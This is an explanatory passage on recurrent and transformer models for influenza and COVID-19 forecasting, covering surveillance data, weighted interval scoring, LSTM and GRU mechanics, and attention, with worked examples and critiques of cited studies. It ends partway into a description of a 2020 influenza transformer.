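# Recurrent and Transformer Models for Forecasting Influenza and COVID-19: Overfitting and Interpretability

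## What is forecast, from what data, and how forecasts are scored

Epidemic forecasting means predicting, usually a few weeks ahead, how many people will fall ill or need hospital care with an infectious disease. For influenza and COVID-19, the data are mostly time series of weekly counts or percentages that health agencies publish for a country, region or state. Many researchers now fit neural networks to these series. A recurrent network processes the series one week at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier weeks, while a transformer compares all the weeks in its input with one another. Both are flexible enough to reproduce almost any pattern in the data used to fit them. Because epidemic series are short and one winter often looks unlike the next, a network can fit accidents of past seasons, which is called overfitting. It is also hard to interpret, since a health official can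 learn very little from its thousands of internal numbers about why it predicts a rise.

Much of this work in the United States is done for FluSight, a yearly exercise that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has organised since the 2013–14 season. FluSight is a forecast hub, which means that many teams submit predictions before the outcome is known and CDC later scores them all the same way. Researchers in the field now widely use its data and scoring rules.

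### The surveillance series

The oldest American series in regular use goes back to the late 1990s and counts symptoms rather than confirmed infections. It tracks influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. Each week about 4,000 outpatient providers report how many patients came with ILI and how many came for any reason, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, and CDC weights the state figures by population to get a national percentage. A visit for COVID-19 counts just as a visit for influenza does. Until 2021–22 the definition excluded illness with a known cause other than influenza. CDC then dropped that exclusion, so percentages from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. To track influenza more closely, some forecasters multiply ILI by the share of laboratory specimens that test positive for influenza.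 Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flusion*, used this product, called ILI+, as one of three inputs to the model that won FluSight in 2023–24.

Hospital admissions are closer to what a health service needs to know. An older network, FluSurv-NET, has tracked confirmed influenza admissions among children since 2003–04 and adults since 2005–06, but it covers only about a tenth of the population. During the pandemic the federal government built a national count, which is now part of CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN). Hospitals had to report COVID-19 data from September 2, 2020 to April 30, 2024, according to CDC's *Hospital Respiratory Data Webinar*. Influenza reporting became compulsory only on February 2, 2022 (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). After a six-month gap in compulsory reporting,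 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, required weekly reports from November 1, 2024. By the autumn of 2026 the series therefore held four winters of compulsory influenza reporting and the end of a fifth.

Counts of confirmed COVID-19 cases start in early 2020. They depend on testing as well as infection, so they rise when more people get tested and fall when people test at home without reporting the results. CDC stopped publishing national case totals in May 2023. Its hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) now share one main target, weekly NHSN hospital admissions, according to the instructions for the *rsv forecast hub*.

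None of these numbers is final when a forecaster needs it. In 2023–24, NHSN released its data at about noon on Wednesday for the week that had ended the previous Saturday. FluSight forecasts were due the same day, so forecasters had no data for the week in progress. Late and corrected reports then change the published figures. The changes to influenza admissions are mostly small. Mathis and colleagues found that 94% of updates to state-level counts in 2021–22, and 83% in 2022–23, moved the count by fewer than 10 admissions, though a change of nine matters more in Wyoming than in Texas. Larger revisions also occurred, so a researcher who tests a model on the corrected figures gives it better data than any forecaster had at the time. Some reports never arrive. For the first week of November 2026, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data in 30 states, including California, Texas and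 New York, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026).

The pandemic also disrupted the influenza record. According to CDC's *About Flu Forecasting*, so little influenza circulated in 2020–21 that the agency collected no forecasts that season. In 2021–22 influenza came in two waves, the second between February and June, when it has normally faded. The following season started early and peaked at 26,600 national admissions in early December. Ray and colleagues excluded 2020–21 and 2021–22 from their training data, along with two seasons distorted by the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. At the start of 2023–24, that left them only one season of NHSN admissions with a typical seasonal shape.

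### What a forecast contains

Teams submit a set of quantiles for each place and week. The 0.9 quantile is the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. FluSight asks for 23 quantiles, at levels 0.01 and 0.025, then every 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, then 0.975 and 0.99. The middle one is the median, and the other 22 form 11 central prediction intervals in pairs. For example, the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound the 95% interval.

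The horizon is the number of weeks ahead being forecast. FluSight used horizons of one to four weeks in its first two seasons with hospital data. In 2023–24 it switched to the current week and the three after it, so forecasts still extended four weeks beyond the latest published figure. RespiCast, the European hub, collects ILI forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 26 countries, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025). An American team that forecasts all four horizons for every state, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the nation submits 4,876 numbers a week.

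CDC merges the submissions into an ensemble by taking the median across teams at each quantile level. The resulting range can be very wide. On November 11, 2026, with 36 groups contributing, CDC forecast between 8,300 and 34,400 national admissions for the week ending November 28. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, at a time of year when admissions were about to climb at an uncertain rate.

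### The weighted interval score

A score for such a forecast has to take account of both where the quantiles lie and how far apart they are. The standard choice is the weighted interval score (WIS), and the simplest route to it is through the quantile score. Let $q$ be the forecast quantile at level $\alpha$ and $y$ the number later observed. Then

$$QS_\alpha(q,y)=\alpha\,\max(y-q,\,0)+(1-\alpha)\,\max(q-y,\,0).$$

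The score is the distance between forecast and outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the side of the miss. An outcome above the 0.25 quantile costs only a quarter of the distance, since the forecaster expected to see it there three times in four. An outcome below it costs three quarters of the distance. With $K$ quantiles, the WIS is twice the average quantile score:

$$WIS=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}2\,QS_{\alpha_k}(q_k,y).$$

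Suppose a forecaster gives three quantiles for next week's admissions in some state, and 150 people are admitted.

| Quantile level | Forecast | Observed minus forecast | Weight | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 70 | 0.25 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 130 | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |

The scores add up to 57.5. Doubling the sum gives 115, and dividing by three gives a WIS of 38.3 admissions. A lower WIS is better. Because of the doubling, the WIS for the median alone equals the absolute error, which is 50 here.

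Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build the same score from prediction intervals, which give it its name. Their version splits the score into parts for interval width, underprediction and overprediction. In the example, 8.3 of the 38.3 comes from width and the other 30 from underprediction.

Because of this split, a narrow forecast scores better than a wide one when it is accurate, but worse when it misses by a lot. Lower scores are better. If 100 admissions follow, a forecast with quantiles of 95, 100 and 105 scores 1.7, against 8.3 for the wider forecast. If 150 follow, it scores 48.3 against 38.3. Over many weeks, forecasters do best by reporting the quantiles they believe, and statisticians call a score with this property proper.

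Earlier FluSight rounds, which forecast ILI, used the logarithmic score. This is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, and it can rank forecasts differently from the WIS. Bracher and colleagues compare a broad forecast centred near 60 with a narrower one centred near 80 when the outcome is 190. The broad forecast has the better logarithmic score because its long tail gives 190 slightly more probability. The narrower one has the better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles lie nearer to 190. The WIS ranking seems more sensible for planning hospital beds, though Bracher and colleagues grant that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single bad miss does great harm. Because the measures differ, scores from the ILI years cannot be compared directly with scores from the admissions years.

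### Baselines, relative scores and coverage

A WIS of 38 means little without knowing how hard the week was to forecast. The score is measured in admissions, so it grows with the epidemic. The FluSight ensemble's average WIS rose from 13.9 in 2021–22 to 51.7 in 2022–23, a much larger season, even though the ensemble did slightly better relative to its benchmark.

That yardstick is the FluSight baseline, a model that repeats the last value. Its median for every horizon is the count from the latest reported week. For the spread, as Mathis and colleagues describe, it uses all the past week-to-week changes in that state, with each change taken both as a rise and as a fall, and it cuts the result off at zero. The baseline contains no seasonality and no trend. It is still awkward to beat when counts barely move, and it fails when they move fast. (CDC also uses "baseline" for the ILI percentage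 above which it considers activity elevated, 3.1% nationally in 2025–26. That is an unrelated threshold.)

Relative WIS divides a model's score by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than repeating last week's value. Because teams may skip difficult weeks or states, Ray and colleagues compare each pair of models only on forecasts that both submitted. They take the ratio of the two models' average scores, then calculate $\theta$, the geometric mean of a model's ratios with all the other models. The relative WIS is the model's $\theta$ divided by the baseline's. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* instead took logarithms of the counts before scoring, so that populous states would not dominate the results, and compared geometric means directly with the baseline. *EpiFlow* (2026) uses a different baseline, the classical time-series model ARIMA. A relative WIS of 0.9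 can therefore represent different levels of performance in different papers, so the denominator is worth checking before comparing them.

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. Well-calibrated 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes. In 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead, so they were too narrow. Coverage alone cannot rank models, since very wide intervals can reach 100%. It is most useful alongside the WIS, as a check on whether a model that scores well also represents uncertainty accurately.

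### The rival families of model

Neural networks compete with three older approaches. The mechanistic one starts from transmission. Its basic form, the SIR model, divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how fast infected people pass the disease on and $\gamma$ how fast they recover. Infections grow as long as $\beta S/N$ exceeds $\gamma$. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$ per day, each early case infects two others, and infections peak when half the population is no longer susceptible. To make a forecast, a modeller estimates these quantities from recent data, runs the equations forward and converts new infections into admissions. The forecast can turn downwards before the data do, because the number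 of susceptible people in the model falls as infections accumulate. But modellers usually start such a model afresh each season, as Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024) point out in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*, so some of its predicted curves can look nothing like any past epidemic.

Autoregression skips transmission and predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent ones:

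$$y_{t+1}=a+b_1y_t+b_2y_{t-1}+\dots+\text{noise}.$$

If $a=0$, $b_1=1.5$ and $b_2=-0.5$, then after weeks of 80 and then 100 admissions, the forecast is $150-40=110$, which is the latest count plus half the latest rise. A forecaster estimates the weights from past data, often for many states at once, and can add terms for the time of year or for other signals. Because the model has few weights, a short series is often enough to estimate them well.

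Gradient boosting builds its forecast from decision trees. A decision tree sorts past examples by simple tests, such as whether last week's count was above 50 or whether the date is before New Year, and gives one prediction for each resulting group. A single small tree gives only crude predictions, so boosting combines many. It starts with the same guess for every example, fits a small tree to the errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the guess, and repeats, often hundreds of times. Boosting that minimizes the quantile score produces quantile forecasts, as the trees in *Flusion* do. A random forest, the other common tree-based model, grows its trees separately and averages their predictions.

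Like autoregressions, recurrent networks and transformers learn from data without transmission equations, but they have far more adjustable weights. In their review *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting*, Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024) write that off-the-shelf versions can use unusual data sources and don't require modellers to design inputs by hand. They list sparse data and explainability among these models' main gaps.

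### Overfitting, and two kinds of explanation

To check whether a model has learned lasting patterns, forecasters divide the historical data into three parts. They adjust the model's weights on the training data and use the validation data to choose settings, such as the size of a network or when to stop training. They hold back the test data until every choice is final. The average error on each part is called the training, validation or test error. The validation error tends to be slightly too low because the forecaster chose the settings that made it low, so the test error is a better guide to future performance.

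A model overfits when it fits features of the training data that do not recur, which makes its error much larger on new data than on the training data. During training, overfitting typically appears as a training error that keeps falling while the validation error levels off and then rises. For example, national influenza admissions peaked in early December in 2022–23, so a flexible model trained only on that winter could learn that admissions fall from mid-December. That rule fits the training data perfectly, but in 2023–24 admissions peaked in the week ending December 30, so the model would have predicted a decline while admissions were still rising. A model can also have high error without overfitting. The last-value baseline misses every sharp turn, but its errors are about as large in old seasons as in new ones.

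Whether anyone can spot such a rule before it does damage depends on how much they can see of how the model works. Explaining a model means describing how it turns inputs into predictions in general, while explaining one forecast means saying why the model produced that number for a particular state and week. In the small autoregression above, the two explanations are nearly the same. The weights 1.5 and −0.5 explain the model, which adds half of the latest change to last week's count. Multiplying each weight by its count explains the forecast of 110, to which last week's count contributed 150 and the previous week's contributed −40. The contribution of one input to one prediction is called an attribution. With hundreds of trees or thousands of network weights, nobody can read either explanation directly from the fitted numbers, and a second method has to estimate the attributions. Even exact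 attributions describe only the model's arithmetic, so an official cannot learn from them whether admissions are rising because of a new strain, the return to school or a batch of late reports.

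## How recurrent networks turn past counts into a forecast

A recurrent network carries a summary of past counts from week to week as a set of numbers called the hidden state, and it computes the forecast from the final week's hidden state. The most common design in epidemic forecasting is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997.

### From weekly counts to training examples

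The functions inside an LSTM flatten out for large inputs, so a network that received raw counts would hardly distinguish 200 admissions from 400. Forecasters therefore rescale the data first. In *The predictive skill of convolutional neural networks models for disease forecasting*, Lee, Ray and Safta (2021) mapped state ILI percentages linearly onto the range from 0 to 1. If a state's admissions ranged from 0 to 400 in the training data, the same method would convert a week with 200 to 0.5, and a forecast of 0.75 back to 300. A later week with 500 would become 1.25, which is outside the training range.

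Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, used a scaling method less sensitive to extreme weeks. They subtracted each region's median and divided by the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. They calculated these figures from the training data alone, because including later seasons would leak information about the future into the inputs.

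The next step is to cut the series into examples. Jafari and colleagues used a window of 52 weeks as the input and the following four weeks as the target. Sliding the window forward by a week gives the next example, so 1,000 weeks of data yield 945 examples, though neighbouring examples share nearly all their weeks. Lee and colleagues kept only the influenza season and joined nine seasons end to end, so October directly follows mid-May in their windows. They tried windows of 16 to 128 weeks, and their LSTM did best with 64 and clearly worse with 128.

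### The gates and the cell state

In the simplest recurrent network, the hidden state $h_t$ for week $t$ depends on that week's scaled count $x_t$ and on the previous hidden state:

$$h_t=\tanh(w x_t+r h_{t-1}+b).$$

The weights $w$, $r$ and $b$ are the same for every week, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. To adjust the weights, the training procedure calculates how much an input from a year ago affects today's forecast. That effect is a product of one factor for each week in between. If every factor is 0.9, the product over 52 weeks is about 0.004, so last winter has almost no influence on the weights. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 142 and training becomes unstable. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients.

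An LSTM reduces the first problem with a second set of numbers, the cell state $c_t$, which can carry a value across many weeks with little change. Three gates control what enters the cell state, what stays and what comes out. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, because the network passes a weighted sum through the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(w_f x_t+r_f h_{t-1}+b_f) &&\text{(forget gate)}\\
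i_t&=\sigma(w_i x_t+r_i h_{t-1}+b_i) &&\text{(input gate)}\\
o_t&=\sigma(w_o x_t+r_o h_{t-1}+b_o) &&\text{(output gate)}\\
g_t&=\tanh(w_g x_t+r_g h_{t-1}+b_g) &&\text{(candidate value)}\\
c_t&=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t &&\text{(cell state)}\\
h_t&=o_t\tanh(c_t) &&\text{(hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The most important line is the one for the cell state, which *Occam's Gates* (2015) gives in the same form. It multiplies the old cell state by the forget gate, then adds the new candidate value multiplied by the input gate. The name "forget gate" is slightly misleading, since a value of 1 keeps all of the old state and a value of 0 erases it. If the forget gate is 0.99 every week, 59% of a value remains after a year.

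A network with a single unit is small enough to calculate by hand. This example assumes that the state above has 200 admissions this week, so $x_t=0.5$, and that the earlier weeks left a hidden state of 0.2 and a cell state of 0.4. The weights are invented.

| Part | $w$, $r$, $b$ | Weighted sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 1, 1, 1 | 1.7 | 0.846 |
| Input gate | 2, 1, −1 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
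| Candidate value | 2, −1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.664 |
| Output gate | 1, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.668 |

The forget gate reduces the old cell state from 0.4 to 0.338, and the input gate adds 0.365 from the candidate value, giving a new cell state of 0.703. Its tanh is 0.606, and multiplying that by the output gate gives a new hidden state of 0.405. If this is the last week of the window, an output layer turns the hidden state into a forecast. With an output weight of 1.5 and no constant, the result is 0.608, or about 243 admissions next week.

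A working network has many such units side by side, and every gate takes the previous hidden states of all of them as inputs. Even with one input series, a layer of 128 units has 66,560 weights. Forecasters often stack two or more layers, so that the hidden states of one become the inputs of the next.

### The output layer and training

The output layer can produce several forecasts from the same hidden state. In *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms* (2026), two stacked layers of 32 units process data from the past 14 days, and the output layer converts the last hidden state into forecasts for each of the next seven days.

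Training starts from random weights. The computer makes forecasts for a batch of windows and measures their error with a loss function, usually the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It then works backwards through the weeks to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Lee and colleagues used batches of 50 windows and went through the training data at most 50 times. They kept the weights from the pass with the lowest error on the 2017–18 season, which they had set aside for validation, and tested them on 2018–19.

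### Gated recurrent units and encoder-decoders

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. It has no separate cell state, and it moves the hidden state part of the way from its old value to a new candidate $\tilde h_t$:

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\,h_{t-1}+z_t\,\tilde h_t.$$

The update gate $z_t$ sets how far the hidden state moves toward the candidate state, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The GRU needs three sets of weights where the LSTM needs four, because a single gate sets both how much to keep and how much to add. *LSTM* (2015), which compares variants of the design, includes an LSTM with the same restriction, in which the forget gate always equals one minus the input gate. For one-week forecasts of state ILI, Lee and colleagues found the GRU more accurate than the LSTM in most of their settings, and extra layers improved either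 network only slightly.

Encoder-decoder networks consist of two recurrent networks. The encoder processes the window and passes its final summary to the decoder, which uses it to produce the forecast one week at a time. The input and the forecast can therefore have different lengths. Lee and colleagues built one from GRUs and tested it in 49 states. One week ahead, its average root-mean-square error was 0.576 percentage points of ILI, compared with 0.587 for ARIMA and 0.622 for repeating the last value. Four weeks ahead, its error was 1.05. The 2% improvement over ARIMA is small, and Lee and colleagues seem to have chosen the network's settings based on its error in the test season, which would make the network look more accurate than it is.

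### Forecasts with uncertainty

Training on squared error gives one number per week, but the forecast hubs ask for 23 quantiles. A network can produce them if it has 23 outputs for each date and is trained with a different loss. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) does this for daily admissions over the next 28 days, so a forecast for one state consists of 644 numbers. The loss is the quantile score, averaged over all levels and days. Apart from data scaling, this is half the WIS, so training directly minimizes the score the hubs use to judge forecasts.

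The quantile score works as a loss because its two penalties balance when each output is at its intended quantile. Raising the 0.9 output by one admission lowers the loss by 0.9 whenever the outcome lies above it and raises the loss by 0.1 whenever the outcome lies below. On average, these changes cancel out when nine outcomes in ten lie below. The loss does not keep the 23 outputs in ascending order, so Wang and colleagues reorder any that cross.

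Another option is for the output layer to give the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a normal distribution. The loss is then the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, which for an observed value $y$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\log s+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term penalises a wide distribution, and the second penalises an outcome many standard deviations from the mean. The forecaster can calculate any quantile from the fitted distribution, and the quantiles never cross. But a normal distribution is symmetrical and allows negative counts, so a distribution made for counts, such as the negative binomial, is usually better for small states.

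### One week at a time or all weeks at once

A network that predicts only one week ahead can produce a four-week forecast. The forecaster adds each prediction to the end of the input window as if it were observed data, drops the oldest week, and runs the network again until it has predicted all four weeks. This is called iterative or recursive forecasting. Direct forecasting predicts every week from observed data alone, using either one network with several outputs or a separate network for each horizon.

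Errors compound in iterative forecasts. Suppose admissions start at 100 and grow by a factor of 1.20 a week, but the network's forecasts grow by a factor of 1.25. The forecast is too high by 5 admissions after one week and by about 37 after four.

| Weeks ahead | True admissions | Forecast | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 125 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 144 | 156 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 173 | 195 | 13.0% |
| 4 | 207 | 244 | 17.7% |

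A 4% error in the first week becomes 18% by the fourth. The real error can grow faster, because the later inputs are the network's own predictions. These tend to be smoother than real counts, and the network was not trained on them.

A direct forecast can also overshoot if the network overestimates current growth, but the network's training loss includes the error at four weeks. If growth of 25% a week seldom lasts a month, the network can therefore learn to forecast less than 244. A one-week network's training loss includes only the error for the first week.

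Jafari and colleagues compared the two methods on about twenty years of ILI data from ten American regions. Both LSTMs had two layers of 128 units and used a 52-week window. The table gives the mean squared error on later weeks from the same regions, averaged over at least five training runs.

| Weeks ahead | Iterative | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.564 |
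| 4 | 0.829 | 0.735 |

The iterative LSTM was 17% better one week ahead, but the direct LSTM was better at every longer horizon, by 11% at four weeks. This is likely because the direct network uses one set of weights for all four weeks, and the later weeks, where errors are larger, contribute most of its training loss. The iterative network can use all its weights to predict the next week. The direct LSTM doesn't compound errors by feeding its forecasts back in, yet its error still grew fivefold between the first week and the fourth. Most of the decline in accuracy at longer horizons therefore comes from the difficulty of forecasting a month ahead, and compounding errors add a smaller part.

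Iterating can add far more error when the one-week network is poor. Zhang and Nawata (2018), in *Multi-step prediction for influenza outbreak by an adjusted long short-term memory*, forecast national ILI up to 13 weeks ahead, training on 2002 to 2012 and testing on the years to 2017. The average percentage error of their iterative LSTM rose from 20% at two weeks to 427% at thirteen with three layers, but only from 9.6% to 13.8% with four. Training a separate network for each horizon gave an average error of about 13% at every depth they tried, while a single network with an output for every horizon did worse, at 18% to 21%.

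So the direct method was at least less fragile. But the good results vary suspiciously little with the forecast horizon, since influenza is much harder to forecast three months ahead than two weeks ahead. Zhang and Nawata stopped training when the error no longer improved, but they describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the test set to decide when to stop, the reported errors are too low.

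### From influenza to COVID-19

Zhang and Nawata used past ILI alone, while other early influenza LSTMs added outside data. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) describes several. Volkova and colleagues combined ILI with features of social-media posts in a pair of LSTMs, which beat older machine-learning methods. Venna and colleagues multiplied an LSTM's forecast by climate and spatial factors they had estimated separately. EpiDeep, another influenza model, combined an LSTM with a method for finding the past seasons most similar to the current one.

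In 2020 researchers applied the same designs to COVID-19, with far less data. Chen, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Feasibility of Multivariate Deep Learning Models in Predicting COVID-19 Epidemic*, had 125 days of figures from Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began. They used encoder-decoder LSTMs to predict three days at a time from the previous three days of ten series, including cases, deaths and discharges. Doubling the number of encoder and decoder layers cut the average error for new cases one day ahead from 919 to 687, but raised it from 470 to 1,168 two days ahead. The test days came after the first wave and the Wuhan lockdown had ended, so errors of this size make the forecasts nearly useless.

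### An LSTM with data on variants

Case counts alone give little warning of a new variant, which can spread for weeks while the total is still flat or falling. Du, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tried to get an earlier signal from genetic sequencing. Their LSTM forecasts weekly cases and deaths in the 50 US states, one to four weeks ahead. Its other inputs include past cases and deaths, vaccinations, hospital data, mobility, symptom surveys and climate.

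The model forecasts iteratively, one week at a time. To forecast the second week, it needs next week's mobility and survey figures as well as next week's cases, which aren't yet known. Du and colleagues therefore used a parallel network to forecast the inputs. Errors in those forecasts also affect the forecasts for later weeks.

Du and colleagues tested the model without the variant data over the 52 weeks from August 2020 to August 2021, using only data that forecasters would have had at the time. Its average percentage error for cases was 22%, 32%, 44% and 57% at one, two, three and four weeks ahead. During fast growth, the model beat the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble more than 60% of the time at every horizon, but it did worse when cases were stable or falling slowly. It also did worse in the Midwest, where the autumn wave of 2020 came early. Du and colleagues trained one network on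 all the states together, so its forecasts tended to follow the dominant national trend.

For the variant test, Du and colleagues chose 39 states that had sequenced at least 5% of their cases in the summer of 2021. They multiplied each variant's share of the sequences by the number of cases, which gave separate series for Alpha, Gamma, Delta and everything else. An LSTM with these inputs can detect fast growth in Delta even when it isn't visible in the total. For forecasts made between June 20 and July 25, 2021, roughly the period when Delta replaced Alpha, this LSTM beat both the ensemble and the same LSTM without variant data, most clearly at three and four weeks. Once Delta accounted for all cases, the version with variant data fell behind, possibly because the other series had suddenly dropped to zero. They saw the same pattern with Omicron.

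Du and colleagues tested what variant data could do if they arrived quickly. They assumed a reporting delay of seven days, but the average was 26. In practice, the signal would have come 19 days later, and it helped with Delta for only about five weeks.

### Two forecasts of hospital and clinic demand

Wang and colleagues trained LSTM networks to forecast COVID-19 admissions over 28 days. Some networks predicted 7 days at a time, others 14 and others all 28, and the team took the median of 15 predictions for each day. Each network processed the past 7 days and the past 28 days in parallel. One input was the admission rate in other states, weighted by the number of Facebook friendships linking them to the state being forecast. The team retrained the networks every week on the latest 15 months of data.

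Over ten weekly forecasts during the Omicron wave, the average WIS was 45.2, against 71.3 for the hub's standard ensemble and 89.1 for repeating the last value. Over fifteen forecasts in the earlier Delta wave, the averages were much closer, at 29.3 against 33.0 for the ensemble.

There are good reasons to discount the Omicron result. Wang and colleagues scored all the models against a seven-day average of admissions, which their own networks had learned to predict, whereas the hub's teams had forecast the raw daily counts. The result also depended heavily on the choice of inputs. Adding a plausible one, COVID-19 cases in socially connected states, raised the average absolute error from 65.7 admissions to 127.3, which was worse than the ensemble's 108.1. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions on the same ten weeks that they used to compare the model with the hub, and a forecaster in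 December 2021 could not have known which version to submit.

The US military's health surveillance division tested a much smaller LSTM in the 2023–24 influenza season. In *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, Cherukuri, Bova and colleagues (2025) forecast the percentage of outpatient visits with an influenza diagnosis one and two weeks ahead. They trained a 50-unit network on a single earlier season. It had the lowest median WIS, on a logarithmic scale, of the individual models at each horizon, though the next-best model's score was only 0.1 higher. Its single-number forecasts were less accurate than repeating the last value, with a median percentage error of 45% against 37.5%. It also missed the peak. Influenza accounted for 0.5% and then 0.8% of visits in the last two weeks of December, while the LSTM and the division's ensemble had forecast about 0.2%.

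## How transformers turn past counts into a forecast

A transformer processes all the weeks in its input window together, without a hidden state that passes from one week to the next. It uses self-attention, which compares the weeks with one another to calculate how much each should contribute. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, where the inputs are pieces of text. In epidemic forecasting, the inputs are usually weekly counts.

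### Queries, keys and values

The network first turns each week's scaled count into a longer list of numbers, called a token. It multiplies the token by three sets of learned weights to get three more lists: a query, a key and a value. To update week $t$, it multiplies that week's query $q_t$ by the key $k_j$ of each week $j$, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is a score for each week in the window. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $a_{tj}$ that add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the values $v_j$:

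$$a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad z_t=\sum_j a_{tj}\,v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. For example, suppose the state from the LSTM calculation had 120, 160 and 200 admissions in the last three weeks, which scale to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Each query, key and value is a single number, and each week's value is its scaled count. The latest week's query is 2, and the keys are made up.

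| Week | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| One week earlier | 0.5 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.4 | 0.098 |
| Two weeks earlier | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.3 | 0.027 |

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is 0.458, or about 183 admissions.

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so this calculation alone could never forecast a rise above 200. Transformers avoid this limit by running several attention calculations, called heads, side by side and combining their outputs with further weights, which can be negative. If a state had 80 admissions and then 100, one head could put nearly all its weight on the latest week and another on the week before. Combining the two with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 gives 110, the same forecast as the small autoregression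 described earlier. A transformer can therefore imitate an autoregression, but training must first find suitable queries, keys and output weights, whereas fitting the autoregression directly requires estimating only three numbers.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one week. When that happens, small adjustments during training hardly change the result. Vaswani and colleagues used queries of 64 numbers. If those numbers vary independently with a variance of 1, undivided scores have a standard deviation of 8, and a week that scores 8 points above another gets about 3,000 times its weight.

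After attention, a small two-layer network processes each week's result separately. The transformer adds the outputs of attention and of this network to their respective inputs, then repeats the block several times. Later blocks compare tokens that contain information from the rest of the window.

### Order and the mask

The self-attention calculation doesn't depend on the order of the weeks. Suppose one state had 80, 120 and then 100 admissions, and another had 120, 80 and then 100. Admissions have just fallen in the first state and risen in the second, but self-attention gives the same output for the latest week in both, because it averages the same three values with the same weights.

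To tell the two apart, a transformer adds a position encoding to each token before the first block. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves:

$$PE_{p,2i}=\sin\!\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/D}}\right),\qquad PE_{p,2i+1}=\cos\!\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/D}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the position in the window, $D$ is the length of the token and $i$ numbers the waves. The fastest wave repeats about every six weeks and the slowest only after tens of thousands, so every position gets its own pattern. When they let the network learn the encoding instead, the results were nearly identical. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, which challenged the transformers of the time with very simple linear models, argues that a position encoding preserves only some of the information about order.

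The encoding also marks only a week's position in the window. The tenth week of the window gets the same pattern whether it falls in January or June, so a forecaster who wants the network to use the season has to add the week of the year as an input or choose a window long enough to show the yearly cycle.

The original transformer has an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. The encoder receives only past weeks, but during training the decoder receives the true counts for the forecast weeks so that it can learn to predict all of them in one pass. A mask prevents the decoder from copying those counts by setting the score of every later week to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, a future week with a score of 3 in the example above would take 64% of the weight. The mask only covers weeks inside the window, so it does not prevent a researcher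 from training on figures that the health agency revised later.

### An influenza transformer from January 2020

In *Deep Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Wu, Green and colleagues (2020) applied this design to ILI with few changes. Their network had four encoder and four decoder blocks. They used CDC data from 2010 to 2018 for the country and every state except Florida, trained one network on all the states, and kept a third of the data for testing.

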